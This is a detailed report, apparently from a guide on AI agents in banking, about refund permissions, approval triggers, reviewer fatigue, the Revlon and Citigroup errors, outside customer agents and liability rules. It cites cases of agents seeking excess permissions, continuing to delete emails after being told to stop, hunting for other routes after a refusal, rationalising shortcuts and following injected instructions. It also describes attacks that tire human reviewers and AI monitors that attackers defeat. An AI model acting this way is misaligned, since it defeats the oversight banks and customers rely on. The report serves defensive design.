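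Muruaga's system does not act if it can't reach the store where it keeps these records. This prevents unrecorded payments, but a failed log can also stop refunds. The bank should also test the log under heavy use. When two programs wrote to Jing's log at the same time, it lost 9.66% of the records without warning, and with eight programs it lost 31.32%. Those figures apply to one piece of software, but a bank with hundreds of sub-agents could have the same problem.

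### When the next agent belongs to another firm

Data Sense's *Response to Consultation* argues that the Financial Stability Board's draft focuses too much on each institution's own use of AI. It warns that agents at different firms could react to one another, creating feedback loops and quickly spreading erroneous transactions. It says firms should block risky actions before they happen, because reviewing logs afterwards can only show damage already done.

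Suppose the refund bank's agent credits £35 to a customer's card, and the card company's agent treats the credit as an error and reverses it. The bank's agent finds that the customer is still owed £35 and pays again. The two agents could repeat this hundreds of times without exceeding their permissions. A limit on the total credited for each charge would stop the bank's side of the loop.

Bidun Group proposes that when agents within a firm call one another, an action should go ahead only if every agent in the chain has permission for it, and that the action should count towards each agent's limits. This would stop the refund agent from using the records agent to change an address, but it would not stop the loop with the card company. Bidun Group also accepts that permitted actions can still be harmful in combination. Agents might assemble private information that no single agent is allowed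 to hold, amplify one another's mistakes or all react to the same signal at once. Neither response gives figures for how often such problems occur.

Tracing responsibility is also harder between firms. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) notes that existing systems for authorising software were designed for a single trust domain and a few handovers. Bidun Group leaves open whose permissions should apply, who should be liable and how anyone would audit a record when each firm controls only its own logs. The refund bank and the card company could agree to attach the same case number to every credit and reversal, and to name someone at each firm to take over after the first reversal.

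## When should an agent's request for more authority be granted?

Suppose a customer complains that her bank charged her a £40 overdraft fee every month for ten months after an employee had promised to waive it. The bank's refund agent finds a note of the promise in the call records and works out that she is owed £400. But the ledger stops the agent from crediting any customer with more than £50 in 30 days, so the agent asks for a higher limit.

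The bank could refuse and have a member of staff settle the complaint. This is the safest option, but the customer may wait three weeks for someone to repeat work the agent has already done. Raising the agent's limit to £400 would be quicker, but the new limit would apply to every customer. Anyone who could mislead the agent into paying £50 could then get £400, and five wrong payments, rather than 40, would use up the £2,000 daily total. The bank could also leave the limit alone and approve a single £400 payment to this customer. If that approval is a mistake, the bank loses at most £400.

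### What the request should contain

An agent's request for one payment can be specific enough for a reviewer to check. The table shows what the request might contain and where the reviewer should get each part.

| Part | The agent's request | Source for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Credit account 31266 for ten overdraft fees | The exact tool call that the ledger would receive |
| Amount | £400, in one payment | The ledger's record of the ten fees |
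| Reason | A member of staff promised to waive the fees | The agent, marked as unchecked |
| Evidence | The note of the call | The call records, which the reviewer opens directly |
| Duration | One payment, before 5 p.m. today | The bank's policy on approvals |

The agent's reason is the least reliable part of the request. If the agent misread the note, its explanation will repeat the mistake. If it took a shortcut, it may offer a plausible justification, as models often did when they cheated in Thaman's tests. If the customer's letter contained a prompt injection, the customer may have supplied the reason. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, AI models acting as approvers caught 30% of bad requests when they saw the agent's description, and 98% when trusted software described the action.

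Agents also ask for more authority than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. In more than 30% of cases, six of the agents chose a tool with excessive permissions when a more limited one would have worked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from inside the company. Asked to set up read-only access to billing records, its model Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. An automatic check detected the mismatch.

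Even an accurate description of a payment can leave out information the reviewer needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file. For the £400 refund, the software should list any earlier credits for the same ten fees. If another team refunded three of them in June, the bank owes the customer only £280.

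### Who decides, and when the agent must ask

An approval trigger is a stated condition under which an agent must stop and get a person's decision. The refund bank might use four: a credit above £50, a second refund of the same fee, a disagreement between the customer's letter and the bank's records, and any action the bank can't reverse. The ledger and the other systems have to apply these triggers, because an agent may treat a routine instruction as permission or forget to ask. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting her emails and carried on when she told it to stop.

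The manager who wants the backlog cleared by Friday shouldn't be the approver, since every refusal leaves another case open. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) identifies this as a general problem with agents, whose users have to pursue their own goals and supervise the agent at the same time. A specialist in the complaints team would be better placed to refuse. The specialist should also be authorised to refund £400 personally, because otherwise staff could use the agent to make payments above their own limits.

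For larger sums, the bank can require dual authorisation, in which two people must approve a payment. The Financial Stability Board recommends human approval or dual authorisation above a threshold for agents that handle customers' funds, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. If the refund bank sets its threshold for a second approval at £1,000, the £400 request needs only one approver.

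### From approval to withdrawal

Just-in-time access gives the agent permission for the £400 payment and takes it away afterwards. It could work like this:

1. **Hold.** The ledger stores the exact payment, which the agent can't edit.
2. **Decide.** The specialist checks the payment against the bank's records and approves it.
3. **Issue.** A separate program creates a credential for that payment only.
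4. **Recheck.** Just before it posts the credit, the ledger confirms that the approval still stands and that the fraud team hasn't added a note.
5. **Withdraw.** The credential stops working after the payment, or at 5 p.m. if the agent hasn't used it.

Surapani and colleagues recommend separating an agent's identity from its authority to act. The refund agent's everyday login would identify it to the ledger but would not let it make the £400 payment. European payment rules already apply a similar idea to people. *Approve What, Exactly?* explains that the code a customer enters for a remote payment is valid for one amount and one payee, and changing either invalidates the code.

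The recheck matters because circumstances can change after the approval. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes an agent that prepares a software release and then loses its approval. The release hasn't changed, so it passes an ordinary check and goes ahead without authority. Rechecking the approval at the moment of release would stop it. In tests, the paper's version of this recheck added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

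A refusal also needs to be enforced. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that agents are designed to look for another route when someone denies them permission. If the specialist refuses the £400 payment, the ledger should reject any credit from the agent for those fees, even £40 for a single fee, until a member of staff has closed the case.

### The Revlon payment, 2020

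All of this relies on the specialist noticing when a request is wrong. In August 2020, three people approved a payment at Citibank that was more than a hundred times too large.

Citibank was administering a loan to Revlon, a cosmetics company, and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Instead, it sent them nearly $900 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan. A February 2021 ruling by Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in New York describes what happened. Under Citibank's "six-eye" procedure for such payments, one employee of a contractor entered the payment, another checked it, and a senior manager at the bank gave final approval.

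In Citibank's loan software, the easiest and perhaps only way to pay the interest was to enter the payment as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan. Staff then had to fill in three fields to divert the principal to an internal account. The first person filled in only one, and the two others who checked the entry also believed that one was enough. The software warned them that money was about to leave the bank, but not how much. They were expecting to pay interest, so the warning gave them no reason to stop.

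Citibank discovered the error the next day. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but others kept more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). Furman ruled that those others could keep the money, but an appeals court overturned his decision in September 2022. Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December, according to Law360's case page *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

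A fourth approver who also misunderstood the fields would probably not have helped. The approvers needed to see that nearly $900 million would leave the bank. At the refund bank, the specialist should likewise see "£400 to account 31266", not a list of settings. Where two people have to approve, the second should work out the amount independently, as an approving agent should.

### The 711 warnings, 2022

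On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The trader saw the amount and still clicked "OK". The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's two main financial regulators, explain how part of the order reached the market.

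The trader checked the order's size in one field on the screen. A price feed had failed, so the software used a price of minus one and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. The system then produced 711 warnings in a single window, with only the first 18 visible. Of the 711, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The trader dismissed the rest, which were soft warnings, with one click and without scrolling down. One soft warning was for the order's total value, but it could not show the figure without the price feed.

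The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. A final window then showed the true value of the remainder, about $196 billion, and the trader approved it. This isn't surprising, because the trader had already seen a reassuring number and dismissed hundreds of warnings.

The biggest gap was the lack of a hard block on the total value of an order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and its limit was $4 billion in 2022. The FCA concluded that a similar block in London would have cancelled the entire order.

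The people who monitored live trading also missed the error. The usual team was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders. Another team's system filtered out most of the alerts, and that team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader had noticed the mistake from the desk's risk figures and stopped the sale about 14 minutes after it began. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it about £61.6 million in total. The PRA stressed that both it and the firm's own risk and compliance staff had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018.

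### How well people review agents

The trader was approving a single order. People who supervise agents may have to approve hundreds of actions, and many develop approval fatigue, meaning they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably safe, but the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent shows them. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

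These results helped Anthropic justify a product that replaces most human approvals with an AI check, so the company had a reason to publish them. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. A bank specialist who has to answer for each refund may be more careful.

In Yan's experiment, 113 people with no software background supervised a simulated agent through a day of everyday tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the unrequested ones. Others first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, so they still had to make most decisions later, and they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Perhaps having written the rules made them feel protected, though the experiment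 didn't test this. The comparison is imperfect because some participants joined the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended.

Better information does seem to help. Hossain and colleagues showed 80 volunteers the same kinds of requests in four different ways.

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
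| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The improvement between the last two rows could be due to chance, because each group had only 20 people. Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, they did no better than people reading the full log.

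A bank that tests a new display should measure how many bad requests its staff catch, rather than rely on whether they say they like it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### Four hundred requests a day

Suppose the refund bank extends its agent to every kind of complaint and the agent makes 400 requests a day. If each takes two minutes to review, the bank needs

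400 × 2 = 800 minutes

or 13 hours and 20 minutes of review a day. That is almost two full-time members of staff who do nothing else and never take a break. If they hurry and spend 33 seconds on each request, as the volunteers with the best display did, the work takes 3 hours and 40 minutes.

Suppose that eight of the 400 requests are wrong. Reviewers who miss a quarter of bad requests would approve two of them, while reviewers who miss 95%, like Anthropic's testers late in a session, would approve seven or eight. Neither rate comes from a bank, but the gap suggests that the number of wrong approvals could depend heavily on whether the reviewer is still paying attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same point by comparing a system that asks a person about five actions a day with one that asks about 500. The second system has a person review more actions, but that person is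 more likely to miss the dangerous one.

An attacker could tire reviewers by making an agent send many harmless requests before a harmful one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates such attacks. The bank should merge duplicate requests and limit how many an agent can make in an hour.

The order of the queue also matters. In an earlier incident at Citigroup's London broker in May 2018, staff dealt with alerts as they arrived, without ranking them by size. They bought 2 million shares for a client but did not see the alert about the matching sale until the market had closed, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

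### How exceptions become standing access

Overworked reviewers can shorten the queue by removing the approval requirement. Suppose a specialist at a bank approves 30 similar refunds of overdraft fees on Tuesday. On Wednesday, the specialist creates an exception that lets the agent refund up to £400 in overdraft fees without approval, intending to remove it once the backlog is clear. The agent finishes the backlog on Friday, but nobody remembers the exception, so the agent is left with standing access that the bank never meant to give it.

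People who use coding agents often let them act without asking. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. However, the Singapore Consensus cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

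Citigroup also had a forgotten exception in 2022. Its trading system suspended sales of a share if the price moved too far from its starting level. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised this limit from 5% to 15%, and they did not review it again until after the error of May 2022. The FCA found that the old limit would have suspended more of the mistaken orders.

The refund bank can find exceptions like these by comparing what the agent can do today with its written policy and listing every difference. Each exception should have an owner and an expiry date, and the list should show how many times it has been renewed. The bank should also count approvals by type. If staff have approved the same kind of request 20 times in a month and refused none, the owner should decide whether to add it to the policy or find out why the agent keeps needing it. *Response to Consultation*,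 a submission to the Financial Stability Board by the compliance consultancy ÆQUOM, warns that as volume grows, review "quietly thins" without anyone deciding that it should. It recommends recording the chosen level of oversight, who chose it and what would cause the firm to reconsider.

Parkinson and colleagues propose building this into the permission system. An agent starts with a small baseline of authority and can borrow more for a limited time, within a range that its owner has set. It pays for the extra authority from a budget that gradually refills. More powerful permissions cost more, as do repeated requests, and the price also depends on a multiplier:

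s = 1 / (1 − φ)

Here φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the agent already has. One such combination is being able to read untrusted text, read sensitive data, and change something or send information out. An agent with one of these three abilities has a multiplier of 1.5, and an agent with two has a multiplier of 3. The system always refuses to grant the third. This would rule out the refund agent in its present form, because it reads customers' letters, sees their account histories and posts credits. The bank would have to give one of those jobs to a separate system.

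When an agent keeps needing the same extra authority, its owner receives a proposal to change the agent's baseline authority. This makes the drift towards standing access visible but might not prevent it, since a busy owner could approve the new baseline as casually as the specialist created the exception. The agent also has no natural reason to save its budget. Parkinson and colleagues have not yet tested the design.

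### Fewer requests and cheaper mistakes

The refund bank can reduce the number of requests that people review by choosing better triggers. Of the 400 a day, perhaps 220 are for fees under £100 that the bank charged twice, and a rules engine could confirm these from the bank's own records. Another 100 might lack evidence, so the system could return them to the agent before anyone reads them. That would leave 80 requests, which would take 2 hours and 40 minutes to review. But the bank would have to pay up to £22,000 a day in refunds without human approval, and a fault in the duplicate-fee rule would lead directly to wrong payments.

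The timing of a request also affects how well people review it. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that checking only at the end of a long task was not enough, because users then had to find the source of an error and redo the work. Checking every step was so tiresome that one participant preferred to do the task without the agent. For a refund, the bank could ask for approval once, after the agent has gathered the evidence and before it pays. The high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests that people may think harder about a whole proposal than about a single step.

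Hard limits work even when nobody is paying attention. At Citigroup, they stopped more than half of the mistaken order after the trader had dismissed every warning that could be dismissed. The refund bank could let specialists approve agent payments of up to £500 and have the ledger refuse anything larger, whatever the reason. The right level is hard to set. Citigroup's hard limit of $2 billion on each share was too high to help much, and the bank cut it to $250 million within days of the error. A limit that is too low blocks valid payments, and staff may then press for exceptions. Limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes closed-off environments for agents as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability.

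Delaying a payment gives people time to notice a mistake. Citigroup had sold only $1.4 billion of shares after 14 minutes, partly because its software spread the sale over the day and partly because other controls had suspended much of the order. Citibank found the Revlon error within a day, so holding the principal overnight could have prevented the loss. However, some payments have deadlines, and a customer whose rent is due tomorrow may need her £400 today. A delay also doesn't help if nobody looks at the payment in the meantime.

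A bank can review an action less strictly beforehand if it can reverse the action afterwards. The refund bank, for example, could show the £400 in the customer's account but not let her spend it until the next day. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests telling reviewers which actions they will be able to undo, so that they can concentrate on the rest. But a payment that looks reversible may not be. Citibank could ask for its money back, but it still spent more than two years in a dispute over $500 million. A bank also can't take back a letter that reveals one customer's history to another.

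With sampling, staff review a random selection of cases after the agent has acted. They can give each case proper attention, and the results show how often the agent is wrong. If eight of a day's 400 decisions are wrong, a daily sample of 20 has about a one in three chance of including at least one of them. Over a working week at that rate, the chance rises to about 87%. Sampling is therefore good at finding a repeated fault but poor at stopping a single large loss. The bank can sample its reviewers' decisions too. ÆQUOM recommends recording who reviewed each case and against what criteria, since a note that says only "reviewed" proves little. The bank could also plant a few false requests in the queue, as Anthropic did, to see how many the staff catch.

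Another AI system can review every request without getting tired. In Anthropic's study, the AI check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw, and its performance did not fall as sessions got longer. But it missed 7% of a set of attacks designed to defeat it, even after Anthropic had strengthened it, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The study covered computer commands, many of which are obviously dangerous, whereas a wrong refund can look just like a right one. An AI reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both use the same model.

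The AI reviewer may still pass decisions to people. In one part of Yan's experiment, an AI model reviewed the 18 actions first and correctly referred all seven unrequested ones to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after its AI check has blocked three actions in a row. After three refusals, the refund bank should instead send the whole case to a specialist, with the reasons attached, and end the agent's part in it.

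The bank could let the AI reviewer approve reversible payments under £100, but allow it only to refuse larger ones or pass them to specialists. The specialists might check less carefully, though, if they assumed that the AI reviewer had already caught the bad payments.

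## Should a bank let in agents that it does not control?

The refund bank chose its own agent's model, set its permissions and can switch it off, but it can do none of this with a customer's agent. Suppose a customer installs a personal agent on her phone and tells it to keep on top of her bills. The agent asks for her bank username and password, and she types them in.

### What a shared password gives away

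An agent that has a customer's password can do everything she can do in the bank's app. She wanted it to pay the electricity company, but it can also empty her savings, apply for a loan or change the phone number that receives her security codes. Unlike a bank, which can limit the permissions of its own service accounts, she can't limit what the password lets the agent do.

When an agent uses a customer's login, the bank sees only that the login is correct, and its log records that the customer paid. If she later denies making a payment, the bank may be unable to tell whether she, her agent or a thief made it. In *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Pape (2026) reports that two speakers at an industry conference said banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer.

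A bank can look for signs of automation, such as very fast clicks or a connection from a data centre. These signs are weaker when the agent works inside the customer's own browser, and people can trigger them too. Suppose agents make 10,000 of a bank's million daily logins, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of human logins. It would block 9,000 agent logins and 9,900 human logins.

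The agent's developer may also store the password, and a thief who broke into the developer's systems could get into the accounts of customers at many banks at once. PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, a personal agent from Meta, from its marketplace because Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials.

### Two narrower kinds of access

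With a data connector, the customer logs in on the bank's own page and chooses which accounts to share. The bank then issues a token to a company such as Plaid, which passes balances and transactions to the agent. The agent never sees the password, and the customer can cancel the token without changing her password.

A payment mandate goes further by letting the agent make payments, but only within limits that the customer sets and the bank enforces. Britain already has something similar, called variable recurring payments. The customer approves a payee, a maximum amount and an end date, and payments within those limits then need no further approval. The largest British banks must offer these for transfers between a customer's own accounts.

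Suppose the customer has £3,000 in her current account, £17,000 in savings and a £1,000 overdraft. In October she wants her agent to pay for electricity until the end of the year.

| Access | What the agent can do | Most it can pay out | How she stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared password | Anything she can do | £21,000, plus any new loan | Change the password and end open sessions |
| Data connector | Read the accounts she chose | Nothing directly | Cancel the token |
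| Mandate: electricity company, £150 a month, until 31 December | Pay one company | £150 × 3 = £450 | Cancel the mandate |

Read-only access still has risks. An agent could reveal a customer's spending to a stranger, and a stranger could send the customer a penny with a prompt injection in the payment reference. In the United States, account and routing numbers can be enough to set up a direct debit, so a connector should leave them out or replace them with numbers that the bank can cancel. If an agent can also make payments, a mandate that allows it to pay only the electricity company won't stop it from paying a wrong bill of £140, but the company can credit the money to the customer's next bill.

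### What the banks did in October 2026

On 13 October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not let in "just any outside agent", because that was too risky for clients and the bank. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan blocks agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting in them. A spokesperson said the bank refuses access when it detects an agent using a customer's banking credentials. The policy therefore depends partly on how well JPMorgan can detect agents.

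JPMorgan still lets customers share data through open banking providers, which run data connectors. Muse uses Plaid to read balances, transactions and investments from accounts that its users choose to connect. It can therefore give users advice about the money in those accounts, but it can't move that money.

Other large banks took a similar position within days. Citi said it did not allow outside agents to log in or make transactions, though customers could still grant read-only access through certain providers. Bank of America told CNBC on 14 October that it was limiting agents' access to deposits while it worked out who would be liable for payments that an AI authorised. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America wanted a person to approve money leaving an account, and that it was working with agent developers to prevent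 customers from losing track of money an agent had moved.

On 22 October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* for Axios that major US banks were already detecting unauthorised agents in customer accounts. The customer had usually given the agent a login, which most banks forbid. Some banks had also tracked agents phoning their call centres or apparently acting without instructions from the user. One executive said the bank struggled to distinguish one agent from another, or agents authorised by customers from those that had broken in.

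Mills relied largely on unnamed sources and gave no figures for cases or losses. The bank can't see the customer's conversation with the agent, so an action that looks independent may be something the customer asked for. Mills's sources said Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents. Morgan Stanley said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", which doesn't rule out agents that customers had invited. In *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills told CBS News that many cases would simply involve customers giving a username or password to an agent the bank had not vetted.

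JPMorgan has since restricted agents' use of its cards while looking for a form of access it can control. In November it began blocking agents from shopping with its credit cards when customers had given them the card details, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). By 7 December it was in talks with technology companies to build its cards into their agents, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Talks With LLMs to Embed Cards in AI Agents* (2026), which cites The Information.

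### How a protocol proves that the customer agreed

An agent can shop safely with a card only if the shop and the bank know which agent is asking and what the customer allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, deals mainly with the customer's permission, while Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced a month later, deals mainly with the agent's identity.

In the original version of Google's protocol, permission takes the form of a mandate, a digital document that the customer signs with a cryptographic key. If she is present for the purchase, it works like this:

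1. **Choose.** The agent finds a pair of running shoes for $95.
2. **Offer.** The shop signs a list of the items, the price and the delivery terms.
3. **Approve.** The customer checks the list on her phone and signs it.
4. **Pay.** The card network and her bank receive a separate mandate, which tells them that an agent took part and whether she was present.

If anyone changes the price to $950 after she signs, the signature no longer matches. She can also sign in advance, for example to allow one pair of running shoes for up to $120 before Friday. The agent can then buy them while she is asleep.

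Under Visa's protocol, the agent signs its requests to the shop's website with its own key. The shop looks up the matching public key in a directory and checks the signature. The signature covers the website's address, a time limit and a number that the agent can use only once, so someone who copies a request can't reuse it later or at another shop. The agent also states whether it is browsing or paying.

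These signatures make some disputes easier to settle. If the customer says she never agreed to a $95 payment, the bank can check for her signature. But a signature proves only that someone used her key, and that person could be a thief holding her unlocked phone. She may also have signed without reading, as people who supervise agents often do.

A permission signed in advance leaves more decisions to the agent. "Running shoes under $120" would allow a pair in the wrong size, or a poor pair from a shop whose website contains a prompt injection. An agent can also be hijacked while its Visa signature remains valid. There also has to be a shared record of used permissions, or an agent could use a permission for one pair of shoes at two shops. The protocols don't specify whether a customer gets a refund for a purchase that was within the limits but wasn't what she wanted.

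Neither protocol makes a shared bank password safe, because an agent that logs in as the customer never has to present a mandate. Meta and the customer-service company Sierra are developing another standard, the Personal Agent Protocol or "Poppy". Hong reports that it would cover how an agent identifies itself and gets the customer's permission for tasks such as buying a sweater or applying for a mortgage. A bank that adopted it would still have to set and enforce its own payment limits.

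### Who pays for an unwanted payment

In the United States, Regulation E covers most electronic payments from a consumer's bank account, including those by debit card. It limits how much a customer can lose to a thief. If she reports a stolen card or password within two business days of learning of the theft, she loses at most $50. After that the limit is generally $500, though she can lose more if she doesn't report a theft within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it.

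These limits protect her only if the payment was unauthorised. Regulation E does not count a payment as unauthorised if she gave the payer her card, code or other means of access, unless she had already told the bank that this person may no longer pay. Under the official commentary, she is fully liable even if that person, such as a relative or co-worker, goes beyond what she allowed.

An AI agent is neither a relative nor a co-worker, and Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. One reading is that the agent is only the customer's tool, so she made the payment herself. Another is that she gave her password to the developer, which then acted for her. If the agent misunderstood her, she probably bears the loss on either reading. Which reading applies matters more if someone else interfered.

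| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss | How settled this is |
|---|---|---|
| The agent books an $800 flight instead of a $200 one | The customer | Fairly settled if she shared her password |
| A thief steals her password from the agent's developer and logs in | Mostly the bank, if she reports it promptly | Fairly settled |
| A prompt injection leads the agent to pay a thief | Either | Unsettled |
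| The agent pays after she has told the bank to stop accepting its payments | The bank | Fairly settled, but hard to prove |

In the third case, the customer can argue that the thief caused the payment and that she never gave the thief any authority. The bank can reply that the payment came from an agent she had let in, which went beyond her instructions just as a careless relative might. Regulation E has no provision written for this. In the fourth case, the bank may owe her the money but can't recognise the agent's payments in order to block them, so changing her password is safer than relying on a notice.

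In November 2026 several banks tried to settle this question through their customer terms. According to the South Korean news site Wikitree (2026), Citi now treats everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act if the customer gave it access, and holds the customer responsible even if someone hacks the agent. Wikitree reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens have also changed their terms, and that a change at Wells Fargo is due on 24 November. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) describes banks telling customers that they are responsible if an agent makes a mistake or someone hacks it.

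A bank can't use a contract to take away the protection that Regulation E gives against unauthorised payments. The regulation's commentary also forbids banks from increasing a customer's liability because she was careless, for example by writing her PIN on her card. Citi's terms may therefore be unenforceable if a thief steals a password from a developer and uses it directly. No court or regulator has yet decided whether the bank's position in those terms is correct when an agent is hijacked.

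Credit cards fall under a different law, which limits a customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is authorised if the person had actual, implied or apparent authority. Authority is apparent when the cardholder's conduct makes it look real. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a cardholder lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. The associate spent over $5,000, and an Alabama appeals court held the cardholder liable. A bank could use the same reasoning against a customer who gave an agent her card number and a spending limit in a chat. The argument would be weaker if she had set the limit in a signed mandate that the bank received and failed to enforce.

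She may have other remedies. She can dispute a credit card charge if the goods never arrive or differ from what the shop agreed to deliver, but not because her agent chose badly. She could also claim against the developer, though the developer's terms may limit what it owes. If the account belongs to a business, different rules apply, and the outcome often depends on whether the bank followed a reasonable security procedure.

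### Security or competition?

The case for keeping agents out is strongest when they use shared passwords. The bank didn't choose the model, can't test its instructions, can't compel the developer to report a break-in and may have to repay stolen money. Hong cites a Cloud Security Alliance note on a campaign in which three AI agents allegedly worked together to breach at least 27 organisations, taking more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them. Criminals ran those agents, so the campaign doesn't show that customers' own agents are dangerous, but it suggests why a bank would want to know whose agent is trying to connect.

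Banks also gain when customers leave their money where it is. Customers earn no interest on about $1.6 trillion at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, according to the Financial Times, as cited in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). If all that money earned 3% elsewhere, its owners would gain $48 billion a year. The real gain would be much smaller, because people and businesses keep some of it for everyday payments. But an agent could check interest rates every hour, far more often than most customers do.

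US lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more, Albu reports. The concern is partly about profit and partly about stability. Banks fund loans with deposits, so if thousands of agents reacted to the same news by withdrawing money, a bank could run short of cash before its staff understood why. A bank could address that by limiting the speed or size of agents' transfers while still letting customers move their savings.

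JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which automatically moves a customer's money between a checking account and higher-earning brokerage products, according to the trade publication Banking Dive. JPMorgan can test Smart Cash, restrict it to certain accounts and repair it, so the security difference between it and an outside agent is real. But Smart Cash also keeps the customer's money at JPMorgan. If the bank objects to outside agents only on security grounds, it should be willing to accept one that works under equally tight limits, even if that agent moves savings to a rival.

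JPMorgan's 2025 dispute with Plaid over access to customer data offers a precedent. JPMorgan found that only 13% of the requests reaching its systems came from customers making transactions, according to PYMNTS. The two companies settled on paid access. JPMorgan can reasonably say that constant requests cost money to answer. But an agent that watches for a low balance has to make requests while the customer is doing something else, and high charges could favour the bank's own tools or the largest technology companies.

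US law gives customers more support for using an agent to get their data than for using one to make payments. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 grants consumers a right to their own financial information and defines "consumer" to include an agent or representative acting for an individual, though Congress was not thinking of AI. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote detailed rules in 2024, then reopened them in 2025 and asked who should count as a representative and whether banks could charge for access to data. A right to information doesn't oblige a bank to accept payment instructions from an agent.

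Customers seem cautious. In PYMNTS's research, only 35% of consumers would let an agent reach their saved payment credentials. Some of those who would may have good reasons. A customer with poor eyesight might find an agent easier to use than the bank's app, and may already share her password with a relative. If the bank blocks every agent and offers no alternative, she may choose an agent that is better at avoiding detection.

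### A narrower way in

Scalable Capital, a German bank, opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026. Hong reports that customers can use these assistants to analyse portfolios, set up savings plans and place trades, but have to approve the trades themselves. The assistants can't make payments or withdraw money, so a hijacked assistant can't send a customer's savings to a thief, although a bad trade can still lose money.

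The refund bank could similarly refuse shared passwords and offer two alternatives. Any agent the customer approves could use a connector to read the accounts she chooses. An agent that identifies itself could also make payments under a mandate, starting with payments to payees she has used before and transfers between accounts in her own name. The bank would publish its security requirements, apply them to its own tools and give developers a way to challenge a refusal. Payments to new payees and large payments would still need her approval on the bank's own screen.

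Even if the bank blocks logins by customers' agents, the agents can still dispute fees by letter or phone. The rules engine allows each customer three automatic refunds a year. Few customers claim all three, but agents could do so for everyone. If 100,000 customers each had three £35 fees refunded, the bank would pay out £10.5 million a year, so it would have to start checking whether each fee was due.

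## What do financial regulators expect of each kind of system?

Regulators hold a bank responsible for its software, so the refund bank can't excuse a wrong payment by blaming a service account, a rule or an agent. They give less detail on how to prevent such a payment. Their advice varies with the kind of system and the country, and much of it was written before banks had agents.

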